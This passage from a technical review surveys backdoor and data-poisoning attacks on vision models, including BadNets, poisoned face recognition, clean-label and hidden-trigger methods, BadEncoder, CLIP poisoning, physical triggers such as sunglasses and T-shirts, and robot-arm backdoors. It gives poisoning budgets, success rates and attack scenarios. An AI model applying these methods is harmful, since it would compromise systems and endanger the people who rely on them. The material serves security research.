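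The attacker can strengthen the backdoor by editing the American model before publishing it. Three groups of neurons in the model's last convolutional layer activate only when the trigger is present, and Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into them by a factor $k$. At $k = 20$, the Swedish model correctly classified 68.3% of clean signs and 45.1% of triggered ones. At $k = 100$, those figures fell to 59.4% and 30.8%.

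The paper describes $k = 20$ as a trade of 3% of clean accuracy for a 25% drop on triggered images. The 25% figure fits the gap to the honest model (70.2% to 45.1%), but the 3% figure doesn't fit the table, where clean accuracy is 4.4 points below the honest model and 6.6 points below the model with the original backdoor. A user who had adapted several pre-trained models to the same task might well have chosen another one.

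This form of the attack can make the Swedish model unreliable, but the attacker doesn't choose which wrong answer it gives. The attack also depends on the user not retraining the convolutional layers. Goldblum and colleagues report that retraining all the layers virtually eliminates this kind of backdoor.

### Fewer poisoned images

An attacker who controls training can use unlimited poisoned data, but most attackers who contribute to someone else's training set can't, so later researchers tried to use less. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know the model or the rest of the training data. Their experiments used a collection of about 600,000 video frames and attacked a face-recognition model that distinguished 1,283 people. Without poisoned data, the model's accuracy was 97.83%. An answer counted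 as a match only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85.

One trigger was a pattern that covers the whole image. If $x$ is the original image and $k$ the pattern, the attacker mixes them as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $\alpha$ sets how visible the pattern is. People can hardly see a random noise pattern at $\alpha = 0.2$. After training on 115 such images, the model's accuracy on clean images was 97.82%. When the attacker then used the pattern at $\alpha = 0.5$, the model identified 97.4% of images as the target person. That rate was 53.7% at $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used in training, and 1.8% at $\alpha = 0.1$.

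An attacker outside the laboratory may be unable to alter the whole image, so Chen and colleagues also used glasses as the trigger. With 57 training pictures of people in digitally added purple sunglasses, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%. The glasses can be faint in the training images, where the trigger needs to be inconspicuous, and fully visible in use, so the attacker does not have to recreate a faint pattern in front of a camera.

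The success rate depended heavily on the choice of trigger. When Chen and colleagues mixed large black-framed glasses faintly into 57 training images, the success rate was 7.25%. It took 577 images for every kind of glasses they tried to exceed 90%. They suggest that purple sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

The paper's smallest attack used five poisoned images. It made the model misidentify one particular photograph with a little noise added, rather than anyone who wears a given object, so it is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor.

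Fifty-seven poisoned images are about 0.01% of the collection, but they all carry the same person's name. Each person has about 470 images on average, so roughly one in ten of the pictures under the target's name would be poisoned. Someone who checked that person's pictures would have a good chance of noticing strangers in sunglasses.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tested how easily inspection finds mislabelled images. They repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and found that 75 mislabelled images (0.15% of the set) were enough to plant a working backdoor. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images, starting with those whose labels looked least probable. The first 300 images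 included more than 20 of the poisoned ones. A victim who finds even a few obviously mislabelled images will probably search for more.

The simplest way around this, putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model can classify a picture of an airplane correctly without the trigger, so learning the trigger barely lowers the loss.

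Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. In their better method, they altered each image slightly to mislead a separate model, as in an adversarial example, while keeping it recognisable to a person. The model being trained then relies less on the airplane's features and more on the trigger. With 75 altered airplanes, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time at the medium and high strengths of alteration. However, the high strength visibly distorted the images, and the medium strength made a few look mislabelled. At the lowest strength, the labels remained plausible, and the attack still worked much better than without the alteration for nearly every class.

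Clean accuracy showed no apparent change unless the entire target class was poisoned. It then fell by up to 10 points, because the model had learned to recognise that class by the trigger alone.

Saha and colleagues went further and kept the trigger out of the training images altogether. They start with an image $t$ from the target class and a source image with the trigger on it, $\tilde{s}$. They then search for a poisoned image $z$ that solves

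$$\min_z \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \epsilon,$$

where $f$ gives the features that a pre-trained network computes from an image. The constraint keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original, so that $z$ looks like $t$ to a person. To the network, $z$ resembles the source image with the trigger. When the victim fine-tunes the last layer, it learns to put images with those features in the target class, although no training image contains the trigger.

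They tested this on pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 800 clean training images of each class and 100 poisoned ones. Over ten random pairs, accuracy on clean images averaged 98.2%, compared with 99.3% without poisoning. In one example, a trigger covering less than 2% of the image lowered accuracy on source images from 98% to 40%. Because there were only two classes, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time.

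The method has demanding conditions. The attacker must compute the poisoned images with the same features that the victim will later use, and the victim must train only the last layer. The poisoned images also make up one-ninth of all images with the target label, so the attacker must supply a substantial part of that class.

### A retest under common conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues give the strongest evidence against these clean-label attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020). They first reproduced both attacks under conditions close to the original ones. Turner and colleagues' method succeeded 86% of the time, and Saha and colleagues' method 69%. They then changed the conditions one at a time, running 100 trials for each.

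Most of the realistic changes weakened the attacks. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images, which developers routinely do to improve accuracy, greatly reduced the success of every attack tested. Turner and colleagues had already found this for their own method, and made up for the loss by repeating the trigger in all four corners of the image. The hidden-trigger attack had been tested on a variant of AlexNet, a network design from 2012. Its success rate fell to 18% on the more modern ResNet-18.

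In the final benchmark on CIFAR-10, the victim trained a network from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. Turner's method succeeded in 1% of trials and the hidden trigger in 2.7%. When the victim instead fine-tuned the last layer of a pre-trained network on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned, the rates were between 5% and 10%, even if the attacker knew the network's weights.

The benchmark limits changes to images more strictly than the original experiments did. To count as clean, a poisoned image could differ from the original by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels at any pixel, including changes made by the trigger. The faintest trigger that Turner and colleagues had tried was twice as strong, and the hidden-trigger attack had originally allowed changes of up to 16 levels. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tightened only this limit to 8 levels, every attack became less effective,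 so the limit explains part of the poor results for both methods. An attacker who doesn't expect anyone to look closely at the images could exceed it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues' results cast doubt on attacks that combine few images, correct labels, inconspicuous changes and an unknown model, the combination an outsider would most want. They did not retest dirty-label attacks such as BadNets or the sunglasses attack, so their results don't count against those. An attack on a single chosen image, without any trigger, still succeeded in 26% of trials in the from-scratch test, so the benchmark doesn't show that poisoning fails in general.

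### Encoders and image-text models

Many vision systems now start from an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train encoders on images without class labels. In contrastive learning, training moves the embeddings of related items, such as two crops of one photograph or an image and its caption, closer together and those of unrelated items further apart. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews attacks that plant backdoors in such systems by tampering with the training data or model updates.

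OpenAI trained CLIP, the best-known image-text model, on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the description whose embedding is closest to the image's.

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis attacked contrastive models that they trained on 3 million captioned images. They pasted a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the image onto various pictures and paired these with captions that mention the target class. The captions were false, but developers collect such datasets without human review. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the set, about half of the attacks on zero-shot classifiers succeeded. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy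 on clean images.

The attacker here has less control than in BadNets, because the poison affects only the embeddings and the user decides what to do with them. Training can also lower the loss on a false pair by moving the caption's embedding instead of the image's. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions, which makes it easier for training to move the image's embedding. Sometimes the backdoor worked in the zero-shot classifier but not in a classifier trained on the same embeddings, and they could not explain why.

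Contrastive learning from images alone poses a further problem for the attacker because there is no label or caption to falsify. According to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), the model must then learn two links from each poisoned image. The trigger links the image to other poisoned images, and its ordinary content links it to the target class. If one link is too strong, the other fails. When the attack works, the loss on poisoned images tends to fall about as fast as on clean ones, whereas models usually learn mislabelled images with an obvious trigger quickly.

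*BadEncoder* (2021) describes an attacker who has the finished encoder, for instance because she downloaded it and plans to publish her own copy. She needs no poisoned training set. She picks a task and a target class, finds a picture of that class on the internet as a reference, and trains the encoder further towards three goals:

- Any image with the trigger should get nearly the same embedding as the reference picture.
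- The reference picture should keep the embedding it had in the clean encoder.
- Clean images should also keep their old embeddings.

If a user later trains a classifier on these embeddings to recognise trucks, for example, it will classify any image with the trigger as a truck. When the encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 and the classifier on a similar collection, STL10, the attack's success rate was 99.73%. Clean accuracy was 76.18%, compared with 76.14% for the clean encoder. Dropping the first goal reduced the success rate to 9%, about what the trigger achieves without a backdoor. Dropping the third reduced clean accuracy to 50% and also made the attack fail, because the classifier no longer recognised the reference picture.

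The same method worked on encoders that Google and OpenAI had released. With Google's encoder, the attack success rate was at least 98.9% on all three tasks, with no loss of clean accuracy. With OpenAI's CLIP it was above 99%, though some of these figures have little practical significance. On a dataset of house numbers, the zero-shot classifier was right on only about 12% of clean images even before the attack, too few to be useful. On STL10, where the classifier was useful, the attack lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

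This attacker achieves much more than the one in the Swedish experiment, because she chooses which wrong answer the classifier gives and the classifier loses almost no accuracy. But she has to guess the user's task and one of its classes in advance, and she needs a reference picture that the user's classifier will get right. *BadEncoder* compares three truck pictures, which gave success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. Using all three together gave 99.2%. The trigger was also large, covering about 10% of the image area in the main tests and 5% with the released encoders. The users in these experiments trained only a classifier on top of the unchanged encoder, so the results don't show that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning of the encoder.

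Editing a finished model doesn't always preserve accuracy this well. In 2026 experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, accuracy fell by several points.

The table below lists the experiments. Brackets show the clean accuracy of a model trained without the backdoor, where reported. The success rates are not strictly comparable because the tasks, triggers and numbers of classes differ.

| Experiment | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
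|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, MNIST digits, single target | Share not stated for the main results; 10% sufficed | At most 0.17 points lower (99.5%) | At least 99.9% |
| Gu and colleagues, US traffic signs, flower | Not stated | 90.2% (90.0%) | 93.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, faces, purple sunglasses | 57 of about 600,000 (0.01%) | 97.5–98.0% (97.83%) | About 90% |
| Chen and colleagues, faces, faint noise pattern | 115 of about 600,000 (0.02%) | 97.82% (97.83%) | 97.4% |
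| Turner and colleagues, CIFAR-10, correct labels | 75 of 50,000 (0.15%) | No apparent change | Over 70% for airplanes |
| Saha and colleagues, ImageNet pairs, hidden trigger | 100 of 1,700 (5.9%) | 98.2% (99.3%) | About 60% in one example |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, CIFAR-10, retest of Turner's method | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | – | 1% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, CIFAR-10, retest of the hidden trigger | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | – | 2.7% |
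| Carlini and Terzis, captioned images | 300 of 3 million (0.01%) | No significant change | About 50% |
| *BadEncoder*, CIFAR-10 encoder used on STL10 | None; attacker edits the encoder | 76.18% (76.14%) | 99.7% |

### Count or share

Researchers usually state the attacker's budget as a share of the training set. A developer can dilute the poison by collecting more clean data, but this helps only if the attack's success depends on that share rather than on the number of poisoned images. Souly and colleagues found that backdooring language models takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, which suggests that more clean data gives little protection. That result may not apply to images, for which the evidence is older and more limited.

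Carlini and Terzis ran the most direct test. They kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the training set from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, so the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. To save computing time, they measured how much more similar the embeddings of two images become when both carry the trigger, instead of measuring the success rate. This increase in similarity predicts how often the model will put the two images in the same class. With 300 poisoned pairs, it stayed almost constant across all training set sizes. With 75, it stayed high up to a million training pairs and fell at 2 and 3 million.

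So the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the training data, up to a point. One likely reason is that every model went through its training data 30 times, so it trained on the 300 poisoned pairs 9,000 times in total, however many clean pairs there were. Clean pairs don't contain the patch, so training on them does little to make the model unlearn it.

The decline with 75 pairs suggests that dilution eventually works. This would fit the theory of Seddik and Seddik, in which a smaller share requires a stronger trigger. A checkerboard patch may be much stronger than necessary at first, so dilution has no visible effect until that excess strength is used up.

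The experiment went no higher than 3 million pairs, less than a hundredth of the size of CLIP's dataset, so it doesn't show how many images an attacker would need to poison a dataset that large. The attacker would need 40,000 of CLIP's 400 million pairs if the required share stayed at 0.01%, but only 300 if the required number stayed constant. Carlini and Terzis also found that larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with a million weights, was erratic with 5 million, and worked every time with 30 million.

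Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share of poisoned images at 1% and changed the size of the training set. The success rates of the four attacks they tested followed no consistent trend. They conclude that the share alone is a poor basis for comparing attacks. Their retest suggests that the number of poisoned images alone is no better. With 500 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set both times, Turner's method succeeded in 86% of trials under the original conditions and 1% under the common conditions.

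## Trials with real objects and cameras

To use a planted backdoor, the attacker has to get the trigger into an image the deployed model will process. How hard that is depends mainly on where the system gets its images.

Some systems, such as filters that check pictures before a website publishes them, accept uploaded files. The person who uploads a file controls every pixel, so even a faint pattern across the whole picture can serve as a trigger, provided it survives any resizing or compression on the server. Other systems, such as those in doors, cars and robots, use their own cameras. The attacker can change only the scene, and distance, angle, light and compression all alter the trigger before it reaches the model.

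The attacker may also have to rely on what the victim does. In *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models*, Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna (2026) imagine a contractor who plants a backdoor in a mushroom-identification app. The client checks the model's accuracy on clean images and releases the app. Six months later someone marks a death cap, the app identifies it as edible, and the user eats it and dies. Dridi and colleagues only imagined this last step, and it is the least convincing one because someone would have to mark the same mushroom that a user later picks, photographs and eats.

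### A face-recognition door

An attacker who wears the trigger himself avoids that problem. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employee who puts on special sunglasses so that a face-recognition system identifies him as the chief executive.

In a hypothetical attack, a company hires a contractor to photograph its staff and train a classifier. An employee's accomplice at the contractor adds photographs of people wearing sunglasses the two have agreed on, and labels them as the chief executive. The company tests the model on held-out photographs, gets the accuracy it asked for and installs the model at the door of a restricted floor. Some weeks later, the employee looks into the camera wearing the sunglasses, and the system opens the door and logs the visit as the chief executive's.

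The two of them need to know that the company will train on these photographs and roughly how the camera will frame a face, but not how the network is designed. They must get a batch of mislabelled photographs past anyone who checks the data, and the employee must reach the door without attracting attention.

They also run several risks. The mislabelled photographs remain in the training set as evidence. Unless the accomplice can try out the finished model, the employee can't test the attack before using it at the door, and a failed attempt may leave a picture of him there. If the attack works, the log may show the chief executive entering the building while she is abroad. A guard may also ask him to take off the sunglasses. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues chose a T-shirt over a hat as their main trigger in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*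 (2025) because security staff rarely ask anyone to take off a T-shirt. A door that also requires a badge would stop the employee unless he had the chief executive's badge.

### Seven accessories

Wenger and colleagues tested a similar attack with real accessories and still photographs, on classifiers that did not control a door. They used a phone to photograph ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, taking 535 ordinary photographs and 2,670 in which the volunteers wore one of seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. They labelled some of the trigger photographs with one volunteer's name and fine-tuned VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet.

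With a quarter of the training set poisoned, every trigger except the earrings had a success rate of 94% to 100% on every model, apart from white tape on DenseNet, which reached only 81%. The paper's claim that all triggers except the earrings exceeded 90% is therefore almost right.

The paper describes the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, but this holds for only some combinations of trigger and network. On VGG16, the six successful triggers lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. On ResNet50, the dots and both tattoos lowered it from 99% to 90%, which a user would notice if they knew the accuracy of an honestly trained model. Sunglasses lowered accuracy by at most 1 point on any of the three networks, so they provide the best evidence that a real object can meet both BadNets conditions.

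The attack needed many poisoned photographs. Wenger and colleagues trained on about 428 ordinary photographs, so a 25% poisoning rate meant adding about 143 with the trigger, all labeled with the target's name. The target had only about 43 ordinary training photographs, so most of the photographs with that label showed somebody else. In a second experiment, they added photographs of 65 public figures, whom the attacker couldn't photograph, and made one of these people the target. Sunglasses still worked 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%.

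The earrings succeeded only 58% to 85% of the time, and clean accuracy fell as low as 63%. Face-recognition networks rely mostly on the centre of the face, so they have difficulty learning a trigger at its edge. Wenger and colleagues think that the network instead links facial features in the poisoned photographs to the target's name, and then misidentifies ordinary photographs that show the same features. When they used image-editing software to move the earrings to the middle of the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck made them less effective. The earrings' size doesn't explain their poor results, since the tattoos were about as small.

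They also tested how well the triggers work when a camera degrades the image. They added blur, compression and noise to the test photographs in software, and the success rate stayed high, especially for the sunglasses and the bandana. In a small trial, they filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting and took stills of the faces from the video, and the attack succeeded 95% of the time. The attacker doesn't need real photographs of the triggers for training, because models trained on digitally added sunglasses or bandanas responded to the real ones about as well.

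All these models classify each face as one of a fixed list of people. Many face-recognition systems instead compare a new face with stored ones, so that the operator can add people without retraining. The experiments don't show whether the attack would work on those systems.

### Accidental activation

Other people also wear sunglasses and bandanas, so an everyday trigger can set off the backdoor when the attacker isn't there. To measure accidental activation, Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these accessories set off the bandana backdoor more than 50% of the time.

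This weakens the argument that an acceptance test can't detect a backdoor, because that argument assumes ordinary images contain nothing like the trigger. If 4% of the user's test photographs show a hat or headband and the model misidentifies half of those, her measured accuracy falls by 2 points, which she might notice.

The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories set it off about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. But this was partly luck, because three volunteers wore eyeglasses in their ordinary photographs, which taught the model that glasses alone don't indicate the target. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three and retrained the model, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time. An attacker can teach the model the difference on purpose by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects. Doing this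 with five other bandanas greatly reduced the false alarms but didn't eliminate them.

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) suggests that popular image collections such as ImageNet may already contain suitable trigger objects. If so, an attacker could create poisoned images just by changing labels. But objects that common would probably also appear in the user's test images.

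Dao and colleagues argue that a trigger that works for everyone is little use, because an innocent coworker might set it off and report the fault, so their attack is meant to work for only one person. Like the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, it relies on slightly altered, correctly labelled photographs of the target that don't show the trigger. They tested it on real still photographs of ten volunteers, and the model was again a standalone classifier.

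The results depended on how much the attacker could alter the training photographs. When 5% or 10% of the target's photographs were changed by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, the best method succeeded 85% to 100% of the time across five pairs of attacker and target. Clean accuracy stayed above 99%. With the 8-level limit that Schwarzschild and colleagues used and 10% of the photographs altered, the success rates for the five pairs were 0%, 22%, 49%, 51% and 98%. The 98% rate may be partly due to the target's own eyeglasses, which perhaps resemble the sunglasses. The model sometimes confused that attacker and target even without poisoned photographs.

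A tennis ball next to a cat was a much weaker trigger than sunglasses. With the looser limit and 10% of the target class altered, it made the model mistake the cat for another animal only 10% to 36% of the time. Dao and colleagues suggest this is because the ball leaves the cat's features in view, whereas sunglasses hide the eyes and nose.

They still call accidental activation a key limitation of their attack, because other objects and other people could also make the model answer with the target's name. They changed the attack to make the model less sensitive to the trigger on other people.

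### Road signs and a T-shirt

Driving systems use object detectors, which draw a box around each object and give it a class and a confidence score. *BadDet* (2022) describes four kinds of attack on them, in which a trigger makes the detector report a nonexistent object, change the class of one object, change the class of every object, or miss an object. In one example, a self-driving car brakes on a motorway because its detector reports a person who isn't there.

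In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (2024), Doan, Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors on videos of real signs and vehicles with real triggers, filmed from moving cars and drones. The usual method of pasting triggers into training images works for classifiers, but it did not produce effective attacks on detectors in these videos. They therefore developed their own method, MORPHING, which they describe as remarkably successful. In demonstration videos on their project page, a detector mistakes an 80 km/h sign for a 110 km/h sign and cars for motorcycles. They also show stop signs that the detector misses altogether.

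*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) finds that existing attacks improve performance only in the digital world, and proposes a trigger that scales with the size of the object, as a real trigger would when a camera moves closer. In *Detector Collapse* (2024), researchers filmed triggers from 1 to 5 metres away and at angles from 15 to 165 degrees. Fixed patterns became much less effective as distance and angle changed, so the researchers used a real basketball instead, which presumably helped because a ball looks much the same from every side.

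Ma and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that such an attack can work on video. Their trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which they bought online for about $3.50. They added 552 photographs of people wearing the shirt to about 14,000 ordinary training images, and drew boxes around everyone except the wearer. They then filmed people with a phone at distances of up to 10 metres, sometimes in groups of more than ten. In nearly all the videos, the camera stood still while the people moved. None of the wearers had appeared in the training photographs. Three detectors, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, missed the wearer in 83% to 100% of the frames of each video, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

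This result is compatible with the failures that Doan and colleagues report, since Ma and colleagues trained on photographs of the real shirt rather than pasted triggers. They also had to anticipate poor light and long distances. Before they added the last 50 photographs, which showed these conditions, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86% of frames on average, and in only 58% in one crowded scene. With the full set, the average was 98%. Another blue shirt with a different picture hid its wearer in 14.5% of frames, while two other shirts had almost no effect. The scoring favours the attacker somewhat, because a badly placed box around the wearer counts as a successful attack.

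A fourth detector, Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, largely resisted the poisoned photographs. It missed the wearer in only 14% of frames on average. This rose to 94% when Ma and colleagues also changed the training procedure, but only an attacker who controls training can do that. In another test, they further trained a backdoored CenterNet model to recognise elephants and stop signs, as a user might. The shirt still hid its wearer in 79% of frames, down from 99%.

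A high success rate on road signs can be misleading because the usual measure counts an attack as successful even when the detector draws two boxes around one sign, one with the attacker's class and one with the true class. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) measured how often each class appeared on real signs collected by Doan and colleagues. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of signs detected as the attacker's class, and the second is the percentage for which the true class was still detected.

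| Detector | *BadDet* | MORPHING, by Doan and colleagues | BadDet+, by Dunnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 80 / 81 | 77 / 83 | 85 / 44 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94 / 99 | 76 / 84 | 90 / 27 |
| DINO | 80 / 22 | 42 / 34 | 82 / 19 |
| YOLOv5 | 82 / 22 | 74 / 30 | 68 / 31 |

The original BadDet attack made Faster R-CNN detect a false sign alongside nearly every real one, but the false detection hardly ever replaced the real one. A car's software would have to choose between the two. BadDet+ suppresses the true class better on most detectors, but the attacker has to control training, and Dunnett and colleagues poisoned half the training images.

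Making signs disappear was harder. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) claims its attack works in both digital and physical settings. When Dunnett and colleagues retested it on the real signs, the detectors missed 0.5% to 38% of them, compared with 60% to 85% under BadDet+. Dunnett and colleagues were comparing rival methods with their own and had to adapt at least one of the rivals, so the older attacks might do better with more careful tuning.

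Recent work continues to move away from printed patterns. *DETOUR* (2026) trains on many views of a real mug so that the backdoor works from different sides and distances. *Phantom* uses an interaction between objects as the trigger, and according to its abstract, the attack remains effective in physical environments.

### Robots

A vision-language-action model uses camera images and a written instruction to control a robot's movements. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers had tested most attacks on such models only in simulation. *BadVLA* (2025), for example, shows simulated robot arms straying from their path when a mug or a red cylinder is in view. When Li and colleagues repeated this attack in simulation with object triggers, the robots failed about 98% of the time on average, counting any tasks they would have failed anyway.

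Li and colleagues then tried to make a robot carry out a whole sequence of actions the attacker chose. They poisoned 4% of the training demonstrations and tested one model on a real arm. The instruction was to put a blue cup on a plate. When a blue cube was in view and the instruction contained the word "magic", the arm was supposed to pick up a piece of fried chicken instead and put it in the bin or on the plate, depending on the version of the attack. The attack succeeded 50% of the time. In simulation, the average success rate was between 48% and 75%, depending on the model.

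This trial went further than those on detectors, because the model's output moved a real machine. But the attacker has to change the instruction as well as the scene, and someone who can change the instruction could often just tell the robot to throw the chicken away. The backdoor would be more useful if the robot refused certain orders or if the attacker could slip the trigger word into somebody else's instruction.

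*FlowHijack* (2026) presents another backdoor on simulated and real robot arms, and one of its triggers is the state of an object in the scene. The trigger in *StepTrigger* (2026) is the contact state of a legged robot's feet, so the attacker doesn't have to show the camera anything.

### Tracking, maps and other sensors

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres per second. If its detector can recognise a stop sign from 50 metres away and its camera takes 30 frames a second, the detector can check for the sign in more than 100 frames before the car reaches it. Software that combines the results from these frames could correct the errors caused by a backdoor that works only at close range. But if the backdoor works in most frames, the same software might discard the few correct results as errors.

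If a detector misses the T-shirt's wearer in 95% of frames, it still detects him about three times a second in video shot at 60 frames per second. A system that raises an alarm at the first detection would catch him, but one that waits for several detections in a row might not. Ma and colleagues scored each frame separately, so their results don't show whether he would more likely be caught or missed.

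A car could also use a map to anticipate a stop sign, and a laser scanner would detect a person whatever he was wearing. Ma and colleagues cite separate backdoor attacks on laser-based and thermal detectors, so a second sensor isn't necessarily safe. But to fool both sensors, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in both models and trigger both at once. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, argue that perception errors spread and grow as they pass into planning and action. The trials on signs and clothing tested detectors alone, so they don't show how often the rest of a vehicle would correct such an error before acting on it.

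## Comparison with adversarial examples

An attacker who uses adversarial examples alters the image at the time of use and not the model, so the model's accuracy on clean images stays the same. Preserving clean accuracy therefore cannot make backdoors more practical than adversarial examples. A backdoor attacker has to work to preserve it and sometimes falls short, as with the bomb trigger in BadNets and some of the accessories that Wenger and colleagues tested.

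Preserved accuracy distinguishes backdoors from poisoning that damages a model. Gu and colleagues draw this distinction between their attack and Shen and colleagues' attack on collaborative training, which a validation set would expose. They acknowledge that their own attacker has more power, since she can change the training procedure, but they consider the result more serious because the model passes validation and fails later, in use. This gives an attacker a good reason to prefer a backdoor to crude poisoning. It has no bearing on the comparison with adversarial examples, because an attacker who never touches the model doesn't have to get it past an acceptance test.

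### What each attacker needs

Any advantage of backdoors over adversarial examples must therefore come from something else. The table compares the two attacks, with a separate column for universal perturbations and printed patches because they share several of the backdoor's advantages.

| | Backdoor | Adversarial example for one image | Universal perturbation or patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before deployment | Some part of the training pipeline | None | None |
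| Knowledge of the model | Little for basic poisoning, more for some clean-label attacks | The weights, answers to queries, or a similar model | The same, plus some sample images |
| Computation and queries at the time of use | None | A new computation for each image, sometimes with many queries | None once the attacker has the pattern |
| Freedom to choose an inconspicuous trigger | Wide, including everyday objects | Faint changes to a file, but usually a visible pattern for a camera | Narrow, because the computation determines the pattern |
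| Reliability across inputs | Often above 90% with wrong labels, much lower for many clean-label attacks | Made for one image only | Sometimes above 90% on a known model, often far lower on an unknown one |
| Who else can use the weakness | Anyone who copies the trigger or builds a substitute | Anyone who can make their own example | Anyone who copies the pattern or makes another |
| What ends it | Retraining on clean data, or a repair that removes the backdoor | A more robust model, at least in part | A more robust model, at least in part |

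A backdoor attacker does most of the work in advance and already knows which sticker to use. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described how laborious it was to use adversarial examples against a car whose software the attackers could not inspect. Each sign took one to four minutes to compute on their own classifier, and they initially expected fewer than 5% to fool the car's. At that rate, they would have had to print hundreds of full-size signs to find a few that worked.

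Backdoor attackers also have the advantage of choosing their trigger. Gu and colleagues contrast their Post-it note with the stickers of Evtimov and colleagues, who had to compute a pattern that would fool an honestly trained network. The later trials with sunglasses and a T-shirt support Gu and colleagues' point. But the choice is limited, since clip-on earrings worked badly for Wenger and colleagues, and an object that is too ordinary will activate the backdoor by accident.

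### Patterns that work on many images

In their survey, Goldblum and colleagues say the key difference is that a backdoor attacker can reuse one trigger across inputs and models. They concede that adversarial changes can also work on many inputs or transfer between models, but call these less effective and cite work from 2017. Later results make this difference look smaller.

A backdoor and an adversarial patch can be described with almost the same formula. Let $x \oplus p$ be the image $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted on it, and let $y_t$ be the target class. The maker of an adversarial patch takes the weights $\theta$ as given and searches for a patch:

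$$\min_p \sum_i l(\theta,\, x_i \oplus p,\, y_t).$$

The backdoor attacker minimises the same sum plus the loss on clean images, but keeps the patch fixed and trains the weights.

This explains why a backdoor attacker can choose a small or innocent-looking trigger, whereas the maker of an adversarial patch needs no access to training but has to exploit whatever the model has already learned. To make a patch work in front of a camera, its maker averages the loss over many angles, distances and lighting conditions, a method called Expectation over Transformation. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces such attacks from the printed patches of Brown and colleagues (2017) to the road-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues (2018).

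Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, criticize the earlier backdoor literature by calling its attacks "weaker versions" of universal perturbations. Both kinds of attack make a model give the attacker's answer on any input, but a backdoor attacker must change the model as well as the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore consider backdoors strictly inferior when the trigger is a pixel pattern.

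Poisoning data does not require strictly more access than computing a universal perturbation. Someone who contributes photographs to a training set may never see the finished model's weights or be able to query it, and some ways of computing a universal perturbation need one or the other. Which kind of access is harder to get depends on the system. An attacker who controls training does have strictly more access, because she also has the finished weights. She could train the model honestly, compute a patch for it and deliver the model with no sign of tampering.

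Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also list advantages that backdoors still have over adversarial examples. A trigger can be much smaller than an adversarial perturbation, and they backdoored an ImageNet model with a single-pixel trigger. A backdoor can also switch a model to another task, such as making a model meant to count faces recognise particular people. They cite an adversarial method that can switch tasks too, but its changes cover almost 90% of the image. The trigger can also be a feature that already occurs in some inputs, such as a rare car colour, so the attacker need not alter anything when the model is used. They point out that almost no earlier backdoor attacks used such triggers.

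### Natural triggers in honest models

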